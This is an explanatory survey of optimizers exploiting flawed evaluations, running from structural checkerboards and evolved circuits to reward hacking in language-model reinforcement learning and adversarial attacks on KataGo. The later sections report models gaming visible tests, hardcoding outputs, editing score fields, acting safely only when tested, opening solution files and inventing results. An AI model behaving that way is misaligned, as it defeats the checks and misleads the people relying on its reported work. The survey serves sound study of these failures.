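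#### Filters

A filter removes checkerboards by blurring. In one version, the program replaces each square's density with a weighted average over its neighborhood before calculating the stiffness. A blurred checkerboard is uniformly half-dense, so the penalty on intermediate densities applies and the pattern loses its eightfold advantage. An older version averages the sensitivities, which measure how much a change in each square's density affects the stiffness. This worked well in practice but began as a rule of thumb. Bourdin (2001) fully justified filtering mathematically for a simple stiffness problem.

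The drawback of filters is that the designer must choose how widely to blur, and the final design depends on that choice. Another remedy is elements with eight or nine nodes, whose edges can curve, although mild checkerboards have occasionally appeared with these too. Limiting the total length of the design's edges also works.

Rahmatalla and Swan tried to rule out checkerboards by assigning densities to the nodes of the mesh instead of the squares. Density then varies continuously across the sheet, so it can't jump from solid to empty at an edge. The checkerboards disappeared, but on the 60-by-10 mesh the optimizer filled the inside of a beam with layers and islands of material that were hard to interpret as a structure. Finer meshes greatly reduced these, and a limit on edge length removed them. Rahmatalla and Swan weren't sure what caused the layers, but they appeared where the mesh was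 too coarse to capture the local arrangement of material, so the optimizer was apparently using a second modeling error.

### Structures that buckle

Optimizing for stiffness ignores buckling, the sudden sideways bowing of a slender part under compression. A designer can account for buckling by maximizing the load at which it occurs, but this creates a subtler problem.

Most structures can buckle in several ways, or modes, each with its own critical load, and the lowest of these loads limits how much the structure can carry. Material that only raises the other loads is wasted, so an optimizer redistributes material until the lowest critical loads coincide. J. M. T. Thompson argued in 1972, and later with G. W. Hunt, that this makes a structure extremely sensitive to small flaws, because modes that are harmless separately can combine to cause collapse. Triantafyllidis and Peek note in *On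 Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids* (1992) that the more design parameters an optimizer controls, the more modes it brings together.

#### A column with two springs

Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) name the Augusti model as a classic example in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*. A rigid upright bar of length L stands on a hinge and carries a load P. At the hinge, one spring of stiffness k resists leaning north or south, and another of the same stiffness resists leaning east or west. A perfectly upright bar becomes unstable when P reaches the critical load P_c = k/L. For a given total stiffness, equal springs give the highest critical load, because with unequal springs the bar would fall at a lower load in the direction the weaker spring resists.

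Suppose the bar starts to lean by an angle θ, in radians, in only one of these directions. The load needed to hold it there is

P/P_c = θ/sin θ ≈ 1 + θ²/6.

This rises with θ, so the bar needs more load to lean further. If it leans by θ both north and east, however, the load is

P/P_c = 2θ √(cos 2θ)/sin 2θ ≈ 1 − θ²/3.

The load the bar can support now falls as it leans, so a constant load makes it collapse. The two modes reinforce each other, because leaning in one direction makes the load push harder in the other.

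Real bars are never perfectly upright. If the bar tilts by θ₀ in each direction before anyone loads it, the load it can hold at angle θ is roughly

P/P_c ≈ 1 − θ₀/θ − θ²/3.

This is greatest when θ³ = 3θ₀/2, which gives a maximum of

P_max/P_c ≈ 1 − (3θ₀/2)^(2/3).

A total diagonal tilt of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, therefore reduces the bar's strength by about 5%. A tilt one-tenth as large still reduces it by 1%, because the loss grows with the two-thirds power of the tilt. This power law, named after the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter, means that careful manufacture helps less than one would hope.

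Separating the modes helps. If one spring were 10% stiffer than the other, a perfect bar would first lean against the weaker spring and could carry slightly more load as it leaned. The second mode would appear only after the bar had leaned by about 21 degrees. Equal springs might still be the best use of the available stiffness, but the real column collapses at a load below P_c and with less warning.

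The loss can be much larger than 5%. Kouhia and colleagues studied a square column designed so that its buckling load and its yield load both equal the required load. In the simpler version of their model, a column 20 times as long as it is thick loses about 20% of its strength if it tilts by a millimeter per meter. A column 10 times as long as it is thick loses about 14% at the same tilt. These figures come from solving the model's equilibrium equation directly. The paper's short formula for the sensitivity omits a cube root and would give impossible losses. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized sensitivity as well as cost, the resulting columns were thicker and made of the weakest permitted material.

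#### Searching for the worst flaw

The direction of the tilt also matters. If the two-spring bar tilts by 0.01 radians due north, it loses 3% of its strength, instead of the 5% it loses when it tilts diagonally. The diagonal is worse because the perfect bar's load falls most steeply in that direction. Triantafyllidis and Peek show that the same rule identifies the worst flaw in any elastic structure whose modes coincide exactly.

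Using the rule means comparing all the ways the perfect structure can buckle. A symmetric structure with m coincident modes can have up to (3^m − 1)/2 of them, not counting mirror images. The bar has two modes, so it can buckle in four ways, along either of the two main directions or either of the two diagonals. With ten modes there can be 29,524 ways, and with twenty about 1.7 billion. If the modes only nearly coincide, the equations are even harder. A targeted search for the worst flaw can therefore take a lot of computation, although the optimizer that made the structure sensitive never had to do one.

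An optimized structure can lose strength without having the worst possible flaw. A tilt of 0.01 radians in any direction reduces the strength of the two-spring bar by at least 3%. Ordinary variation in manufacturing is enough to cause this loss, so random disturbances do reveal the weakness in this case.

The checkerboard's stiffness is a calculation error, but a perfect bar would carry the critical load P_c, and a finer mesh would not change that value. But the optimizer's design depends on the bar being closer to perfect than anyone can make it.

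### Evolved circuits

A program that scores designs by building and testing them has no simulation to exploit, but it can still find designs that work for reasons the engineers' description leaves out.

The best-known example is an experiment by Adrian Thompson (not the Thompson who worked on buckling), described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). An evolutionary algorithm configured part of a chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic units, or cells, that software can rewire. The algorithm could use 100 cells but had no clock or other timing device, although each cell responds in a few nanoseconds and the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly.

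A string of 1,800 bits set the chip's configuration. The algorithm began with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the better ones, with occasional mutations. None of the first 50 could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit showed no visible faults. The whole run lasted 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, while the number of possible configurations is about 10⁵⁴².

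The score had to reward small improvements. It measured the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones, so a circuit that responded slightly differently to them scored better than one that didn't. Earlier attempts, which scored only whether the voltage was above or below the threshold for a digital 1, had failed.

Thompson then forced individual cells to a constant output to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely, so a diagram of the digital logic couldn't explain how the circuit worked. These cells may have acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbors.

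The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation was almost perfect in the new area, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range that had occurred during the run, but began to make errors when the chip was hotter or colder.

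This circuit met its scoring criterion, and Thompson had deliberately removed the usual design rules to see how evolution would use the chip's physics, so it would be unfair to call the result a failure. But an engineer who assumed the chip was a set of on-off switches would have been wrong about how it worked and when it would stop working.

#### An accidental radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report a clearer mismatch between score and purpose. Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, at 25 kHz. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits scored well but didn't oscillate stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as their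 aerials.

This was possible because Layzell had rewarded circuits for strong output as well as for oscillation, even if the output was just noise. A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation had made no progress. The added reward helped the algorithm progress towards oscillators, but it also rewarded amplifiers. The circuit's signal only had to remain steady for the two milliseconds during which the equipment measured its frequency, and a radio signal it had picked up could do that.

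Even some genuine oscillators depended on their surroundings, and some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the measuring oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed without it. Simulated copies of the 25 kHz oscillators didn't oscillate, even after the researchers added the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits. In these cases the physical test accurately measured how the circuit behaved, but only under the conditions in one laboratory.

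### Learned models

Physical tests and detailed simulations are often too slow to run thousands of times, so many engineers train a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the results and then optimize designs against it. The optimizer is again working with a faulty model, and the surrogate's errors are less predictable than those of finite-element models.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that the data used to train a surrogate may include few designs as good as the ones people want. A search for better designs then moves away from the data, to places where the surrogate is unreliable. *Deep Generative Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (2025) breaks the true error of a design into the error that the surrogate predicts and a remainder that depends on the surrogate's mistakes. An optimizer that minimizes only the predicted error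 does nothing to keep the remainder small.

Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026) considers networks that predict how light passes through a pattern of materials. Such a network can be accurate on the random patterns it was trained on but badly wrong on orderly ones, such as rings that trap light. Useful devices are more likely to be orderly than random, so testing on random patterns would mostly miss the errors that matter.

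#### A glider with an impossible wing

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, measured the effect on a small glider. Their program jointly optimized the wing's shape, described by 18 numbers, and the way the glider flies. It predicted lift and drag using NeuralFoil, a network trained on results from the airflow simulator XFoil. NeuralFoil also gives a confidence level for each prediction. In one task, the glider had to land softly in the shortest possible distance, and they ran the program with and without a rule that confidence must stay high along the flight path.

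| | With the confidence rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| NeuralFoil's average confidence | 0.97 | Nearly 0 |
| Median error against XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave an answer |
| Wing | Valid shape | Upper surface crosses the lower one |

Without the rule, the predicted cost was 17% lower, but nobody could build the wing. XFoil gave no answer for 92% of the conditions near the flight path, so the 13% error covers only the remaining 8%. The optimizer minimized the predicted cost, and nothing in its goal kept it near shapes that the network had learned about.

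With the rule in place, the program still increased the glider's average range in a different task from 24 to 60 meters, as calculated by XFoil rather than the network. A surrogate can therefore support a lot of optimization if it has a reliable way to indicate its own limits.

#### The same surrogate on other tasks

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) assembles 103 aerodynamic design tasks, covering wings, aircraft and a car, and runs several kinds of optimizer on them, including some in which a language model proposes the designs.

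Two of the tasks used NeuralFoil. In one, the goal was low drag under several flight conditions at once. For the best designs from all the optimizers, NeuralFoil's result was within 2.67% of XFoil's, hardly worse than the network's average drag error of 0.37% to 2%, depending on the type of flow. In the other, the goal was the highest ratio of lift to drag under a single condition. The two programs differed by about 9% for the best design, and by up to 18% for some designs the optimizers tried along the way. Dividing lift by drag magnifies errors in drag, and the search had also moved to the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. The same network's errors can therefore be nearly harmless or seriously misleading, depending on the goal and on what limits the search.

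The car task went worse. Every optimizer found a car with very low predicted drag, but all of these cars were visibly unrealistic, with a drooping rear. The researchers had no simulator to check the true drag, so the predictions could in principle be right. In that case the fault would lie in the goal, which didn't require enough clearance between the rear of the car and the road. Either way, very different search methods produced the same kind of bad design, so one program's unlucky run can't explain it.

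### Remembered failures

People remember these cases because something odd happened, and they rarely write papers about routine designs that worked, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often ordinary optimization ends this way. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that *only* a search aimed at failure can reach rare failures. The checkerboard is one, and engineers can reproduce it by turning off the filter.

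To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to know how many optimization runs could have produced a failure. They could fix a list of tasks in advance, run each optimizer with a set budget, and test every winning design with a more accurate method than the one that guided the search. The failure rate would be the share of winners that fall short of their predicted score by more than an agreed amount. Testing randomly chosen designs the same way would show how much of the problem comes from optimization, and repeating the runs with larger budgets would show whether more optimization makes it worse. Real objects would also need tests under slightly different conditions, because the two-spring bar and the evolved circuits pass any test that reproduces the conditions assumed in their design.

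The evolved radio came from a set of 20 runs, of which ten produced real oscillators and some of the rest produced radios. Twenty runs are far too few to estimate a general rate, especially as the score rewarded amplifiers unusually well. Fazliani and colleagues have most of what a larger count requires, including accurate simulators for many of their tasks, but they leave a more thorough, standardized check of the winning designs to future releases.

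In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) calculate how many expensive tests such a count needs. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one design in 1,000, and a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random candidates. If the overrated designs outscore all others, the program picks an overrated design in 63% of runs, even though the surrogate is right on 99.9% of randomly chosen designs.

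Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the winners. To be 95% confident that fewer than one winner in 20 is bad, an engineer can repeat the whole selection 59 times and check that all 59 winners are good. Testing randomly chosen designs instead could take about 60,000 tests with no failures to give the same assurance, because the engineer would have to show that bad designs are rarer than one in 20,000. Ma and Zhao compared the two approaches on design problems for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Across 432 trained surrogates, a score based on winners closely tracked the quality of the final choices, while the usual measure of average accuracy predicted it only weakly in some settings. Each result applies to one surrogate and one way of generating candidates, so engineers have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the surrogate or the candidates change.

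## Controlled experiments on which loopholes reinforcement learning finds

In experiments with reinforcement learning, researchers know the loopholes before training starts, and training rewards only a high score. They count every run, whether or not an exploit appears.

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). A language model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program or a second model scores each one. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of this change depends on the answer's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose eight answers each score 0 or 1. If only one scores 1, its advantage is about 2.5. If six do, each has an advantage of about 0.5. Training can't reinforce an answer that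 the model never writes, however well it would have scored. But if a rare answer scores well, the model starts to write it slightly more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. An exploit can grow this way from a few percent of a model's answers to most of them within a few hundred steps.

### Overoptimized reward models

A reward model learns its scores from people's preferences. The standard early work on what goes wrong is *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first posted in 2022. Lyu and colleagues cite it for the finding that the gap between a learned reward model's scores and the true objective grows with optimization pressure. That growing gap is evidence of a problem but doesn't identify the loophole.

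Later researchers have looked for particular exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured three of them before and after training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, without any special protection. These are their results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
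| Sycophancy rate (giving way when a user disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% |
| Average length of an answer, in tokens | 142 | 341 |
| Programs that game the visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% |

The share of programs that gamed the tests rose about fifteenfold, while the share that really worked also rose. A developer who looked only at the last row would have concluded that training had gone well. The two other models in the study changed similarly, with gaming rising from about 4% to between 55% and 61%. All three models gamed some tests before this training, so it had plenty of examples to amplify.

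### Predicting which loophole comes first

Amplification alone doesn't determine which of several loopholes a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward was a judge model's verdict. The 14 families of worthless answers include the lone curly bracket, random characters, the single word "True" and a claim that "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer.

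Before each run, the team measured how often the policy wrote answers from each family and, on 471 problems, how often the judge accepted them. The policy writes 256 answers per training step, so multiplying the two rates by 256 gives a family's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step at the start of training. In one run, the policy wrote the bracket in 2.46% of its answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, so the bracket's exposure was about 4.3.

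The policy naturally writes too few worthless answers for such an experiment, so the team first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless strings. Each family of strings made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team prepared three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages among the families, so a family's share didn't depend on how readily the judges accept it.

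The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each:

- Twenty-four runs combined four judges, three versions of the policy and two sets of problems. The original model had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven.
- Nine runs tested three more judges on the hard problems.
- Three control runs used a policy whose fine-tuning examples contained no worthless strings.

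Every 10 steps, the policy answered each of 100 test problems twice. The team recorded an *exploitation event* when, in two consecutive tests, one family's accepted wrong answers made up a share of the 200 answers at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start of the run.

Twelve runs had an event. In all 12, the first family that the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

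| Score computed before training | First loophole named correctly | AUROC, first 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the answer | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the answer | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank families | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited family scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judge's acceptance rate did well on this measure, probably because it rules out the many strings that a given judge hardly ever accepts. It was much worse at identifying which family was exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, the first family exploited did not rank highest on either of the two rates alone.

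A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to its weaknesses. On 1,000 ordinary answers, one judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But the more accurate judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. Even the largest judge, a 35-billion-parameter model from 2026, accepted the bracket on 84.7% of problems and almost nothing else.

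#### Predictions recorded in advance

The team recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In six of these, they seeded only two families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two separate rates predicted different first loopholes. Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in all six runs, and every event fell within the predicted range of steps.

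In the other four runs, the team simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one family. Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted string on 30% of problems and the policy's ordinary answers on 26%, so training did little to favor the string, and the policy exploited another family instead. Patching the loophole that originally came first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

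The evidence is good but comes from a small experiment. The 12 main runs with events started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. The six two-family runs help with this because each had its own starting policy. All the runs used one small model, and only the 14 known families could count as events.

### Starting frequency

The runs without seeding give the best support here for the argument from rarity. In one, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against the judge that accepts the bracket on 63% of problems. The policy produced 5 worthless answers in 76,800, and there was no exploitation event. At the original model's rate of one in 9,200, we would expect about eight, so there is no sign that training made such answers more common.

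Three control runs, separate from this check, used the most vulnerable of the original four judges and also had no events. All three matching runs with seeding used the same judge and hard problems and did have events, which is good evidence that starting frequency matters causally. The effect of dose is less certain. Among the first 24 runs, events occurred for 7 of 112 combinations of run and family at the 4.0% dose, 2 of 112 at 1.2% and none at 0.3%. A pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

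In the main runs, every event had an exposure of at least 1.92. At that level, about one in 133 of the policy's answers is both worthless and accepted. The original model's exposure would have been below 0.03 for all 14 families combined, even if the judge had accepted every worthless answer.

The time before an event was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. Extended down to the original model's exposure, the team's fitted curve predicts an event after about 11,000 steps, or nearly 3 million answers. That is far outside the range they tested, and the policy might stop writing these strings before then. But the calculation suggests that 300 steps without an exploit are weak evidence about a run many times longer.

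#### Examples that slip into training data

Starting frequency can also rise by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in one file and the test for its solution in another. The models could earn the reward honestly by combining the given numbers to reach a target, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passed. When they trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

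The team then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. To keep only good solutions, they had selected every one that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini had cheated, which it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But the examples of cheating made it possible for several models to start cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates above 96% in the final evaluation.

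Frequency wasn't the only factor. After the same fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. In another test, the team gave three small models 2,000 examples each and varied the share of cheating solutions. Cheating began later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. In one model, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80% at every share, so a lower share only delayed the cheating. In the other two, the 5% share also led to less cheating in the end.

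The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. A model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone always changed the puzzle, usually by moving the target to a number it could reach. A model that had seen o4-mini's solutions almost always rewrote the test. These were different models, so the examples may not be the only cause of the difference.

#### Exploits without seeded examples

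Other experiments plant the flaw but do not intervene on the policy directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions or answer health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had an irrelevant feature. Depending on the run, the feature was a specific word, a fixed format, a blessing or praise for the answer itself. The model began exploiting the bonus in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks, but they did not test this.

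IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes four training environments with planted flaws:

- In one, models could tell from the style of a prompt whether they were in a test, and behave safely only then.
- In another, they graded their own answers and faced only occasional audits.
- The third rewarded summaries for overlapping with a reference text word by word.
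- In the fourth, models could edit the field that held their score.

Models developed exploits in almost every environment without being told to cheat. In the first two, they found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more and more often. In the summary task, the exploit earned reward from the start. These accounts fit the amplification mechanism well, but IBM Research gives no starting frequencies or rates, so they can't help determine how rare an exploit can be and still take hold.

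### Payoff compared with the alternatives

A loophole spreads only if it earns more reward than the policy's other answers, so problem difficulty mattered a great deal in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse. Some families didn't spread on the easy problems even at exposures of up to 9.4, about five times the level at which events appeared elsewhere.

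The formula for the advantage explains most of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem but only 0.7 on an easy one. A rejected exploit also gets a negative advantage. If a judge accepts the bracket 63% of the time and ordinary answers just as often, writing the bracket gives the policy no advantage on average. The hard and easy problems also came from different collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect.

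This limits the argument from selection, which requires only that some failures score high. A failure must also score higher than the optimizer can by doing the task as intended. An optimizer that already does the task well gains little from switching to a loophole, but the same loophole offers a larger gain as the task gets harder.

A higher acceptance rate can also overturn an early lead. In three of the six two-family runs, a second family replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training had been only 0.89 to 1.46, below the level of any first event. The judge accepted the second family more often than the leading exploit, so the second family had the advantage once the leading exploit filled most of the policy's output. Starting frequency and acceptance together predicted the first loophole, but the final one depended more on acceptance, as long as the policy still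 sampled it.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write programs that only had to pass a few visible tests. At first, most programs that passed only these tests were genuine but faulty attempts. Programs with hardcoded expected outputs were much rarer, yet they came to dominate training. One plausible reason is that hardcoded programs pass the visible tests reliably, while faulty attempts pass only by luck.

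An exploit may spread at first because it happens to appear in good answers, before the model produces it for its own sake. Wang and colleagues checked whether answers with an irrelevant feature tended to be good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had set in. In instruction following, self-praise was more common in bad answers, and its exploitation took hold at step 478. A specific word was slightly more common in good answers, and its exploitation took hold at step 116. The fixed format fell between the two, both in how closely it was associated with good answers and in when its exploitation took hold. In the health task, too, features more closely associated with good answers were exploited sooner. The bonus was 0.5 every time, so its size can't explain the differences. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just six cases and no control for how common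 the features were at the start.

Changing the reward can also suppress an exploit that a model has already seen. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the number puzzle from Countdown-Code with human-style demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. A policy whose only reward was the test result quickly learned to cheat. When the researchers added a second reward learned from the demonstrations, cheating stayed minimal and accuracy nearly matched that of a policy trained on the true score. They caution that this will not always work, because it depends on good behavior being common enough in the demonstrations to counteract the exploit.

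### Amount and order of training

Deng and colleagues did 325 training runs with two models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with known loopholes. In one task the tests were visible, and in another the model could write its own, easier test. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the sampled programs exploited the loophole.

A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. For the same starting model, the onset varied a lot with the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems. Hacking began earlier with more answers per problem, as expected if the policy must first find the exploit by chance. It also tended to begin earlier when training started with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few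 honest answers compete with the exploit.

These findings are compatible with the success of exposure as a predictor because the two teams compared different things. Lyu and colleagues compared several loopholes within a single run, where the number of answers, the learning rate and the problems were the same for all of them. Deng and colleagues compared runs in which these conditions differed. Exposure can determine the order in which reinforcement learning finds loopholes without determining how quickly it finds them.

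Chance played a large part too. When the team used five runs of a training plan to estimate the typical onset in five other runs of the same plan, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. A simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model had a lower error, 11.3%, on eight plans for the larger model. The team then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, which delayed the onset in real training runs by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. The new orders didn't remove the loophole, but a training run that stops before the onset may never exploit it on a large scale.

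### Exploits in finished models

The experiments so far track how exploits spread during training. Tests of finished models can't track that spread, but they cover much more capable systems and more realistic tasks.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as searching server logs or speeding up a program, and let them run commands and read files. Thaman set up the tasks as public evaluations commonly are, with some of the grading material within reach, rather than adding weaknesses to them. One model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. Another invented plausible results for a machine learning task and submitted an empty file in place of the model it was supposed to train.

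DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). Developers trained both from the same base model, V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero directly by reinforcement learning. The figures therefore don't compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, and Thaman calls the comparison observational. The gap was similar in all four kinds of task, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

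Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high exploit rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included it, used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same exploits available, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. None of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder versions. Simple protections, such as stricter checks and less access to files, cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly affected task success.

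#### Searching for a planted flaw

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text games and automatically recorded whenever a model used one. The models could browse files as they played. Some games had a file with the solution, and others had a bug in their source code. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

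All 12 models in the main comparison used at least one kind of flaw, with average rates ranging from 8.5% for gpt-5.4 to 28.5% for grok-4.1-fast. A series of three games counted as one case, and a model only had to use a flaw once in the series for the case to count. A model that rarely used one kind of flaw could still use another more often. For example, gpt-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of cases.

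In another test, models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with a solution file among the other files. The models remembered the earlier games, and each played 20 such series. Gpt-5-codex, claude-sonnet-4.6 and gemini-3.1-pro all used the file, though they often needed several games to find it. Roth and colleagues report that once a model had used the file, it "almost certainly" did so again. This is unsurprising, because the model no longer had to search. A model may also cheat early in the series where it is most inclined to cheat, so the high repeat rate doesn't prove that the first use caused the later ones.

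Two models, qwen3.6-plus and kimi-k2.5, never used the file in these ten-game series. But when the prompt told them where it was, they used it every time. When they had to look for it, even in the folder where they started, their rate fell to zero. They evidently had no consistent aversion to cheating. A low rate can therefore mean that a model didn't search, and a small hint about the location may remove that protection. (Both models did use planted flaws in the main comparison, so they do sometimes search.)

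For the other three models, the rate fell as the file became harder to find and generally rose as the games became harder to win. Telling models not to cheat reduced the rate, but not to zero. Some of these cases may be less serious than the word "hack" implies, because a model that opens a file while exploring is recorded the same way as one that opens it to cheat, and the standard instructions didn't forbid reading other files.

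### What small models and planted flaws leave open

The judges' weaknesses in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* are real, and only their frequency in the policy's output is artificial. In most of the other training experiments, researchers also chose the loophole. They had good reason to pick one that a small model could find in an affordable run, since an experiment is uninformative if the model never exploits the loophole. The share of planted loopholes that models exploit therefore can't be used to estimate the share they would exploit in a large commercial training environment, where nobody knows how many loopholes there are or how hard they are to reach.

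Small models also write short answers, so it is easy to measure how often each one appears. A more capable model can read the files around it, notice how the scoring works and plan an exploit it has never used before. The chance that it does this depends on what it finds as it works, so a few thousand samples from the start of training may not show how likely the exploit is. None of these training experiments tracked how such an exploit first appears in a policy's output.

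Even for simple exploits, a check before training must sample enough answers for the length of the run that follows. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of problems. If a kind of answer never appears among 4,000, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,300, at 95% confidence. That sample was large enough for runs of 76,800 answers, because such a rare kind of answer was unlikely to become dominant so quickly. In a run of 10 million answers, the policy could produce it about 7,500 times, even if training did not encourage it.

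## Weaknesses that strong optimizers missed: Go programs and software testing

The best evidence that some exploits need a targeted search comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, had a weakness it could have exploited to beat copies of itself almost every time. It trained to win by playing about 57 million games against itself without finding this weakness. Researchers trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo, and it found the weakness with about a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo.

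In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why self-play should leave no weakness

KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns promising moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A search uses these to explore possible continuations, one step (or "visit") at a time, and chooses better moves than the network does alone. KataGo plays games against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the search's moves and the winner. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

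Mathematicians have proved that idealized self-play produces a player that nobody can exploit. In one version, each side repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of everything the other side has played. If one side had a weakness, the other side's best reply would exploit it, and the first side would learn to counter that reply in later rounds. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the two sides' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. At that equilibrium, no opponent could expect to win more than half its games of Go if colors were drawn at random.

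Real self-play only approximates this process. KataGo plays against its current self instead of an average of past players, and this approach can fail even in simple games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always counters the opponent's latest strategy cycles through rock, paper and scissors without settling. KataGo also improves in small steps rather than calculating the best reply among all possible strategies, which would be infeasible in a game with about 10¹⁷² positions.

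### Training an adversary

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. (This Wang is not the one who studied rubric-based training.) The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights or gradients. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

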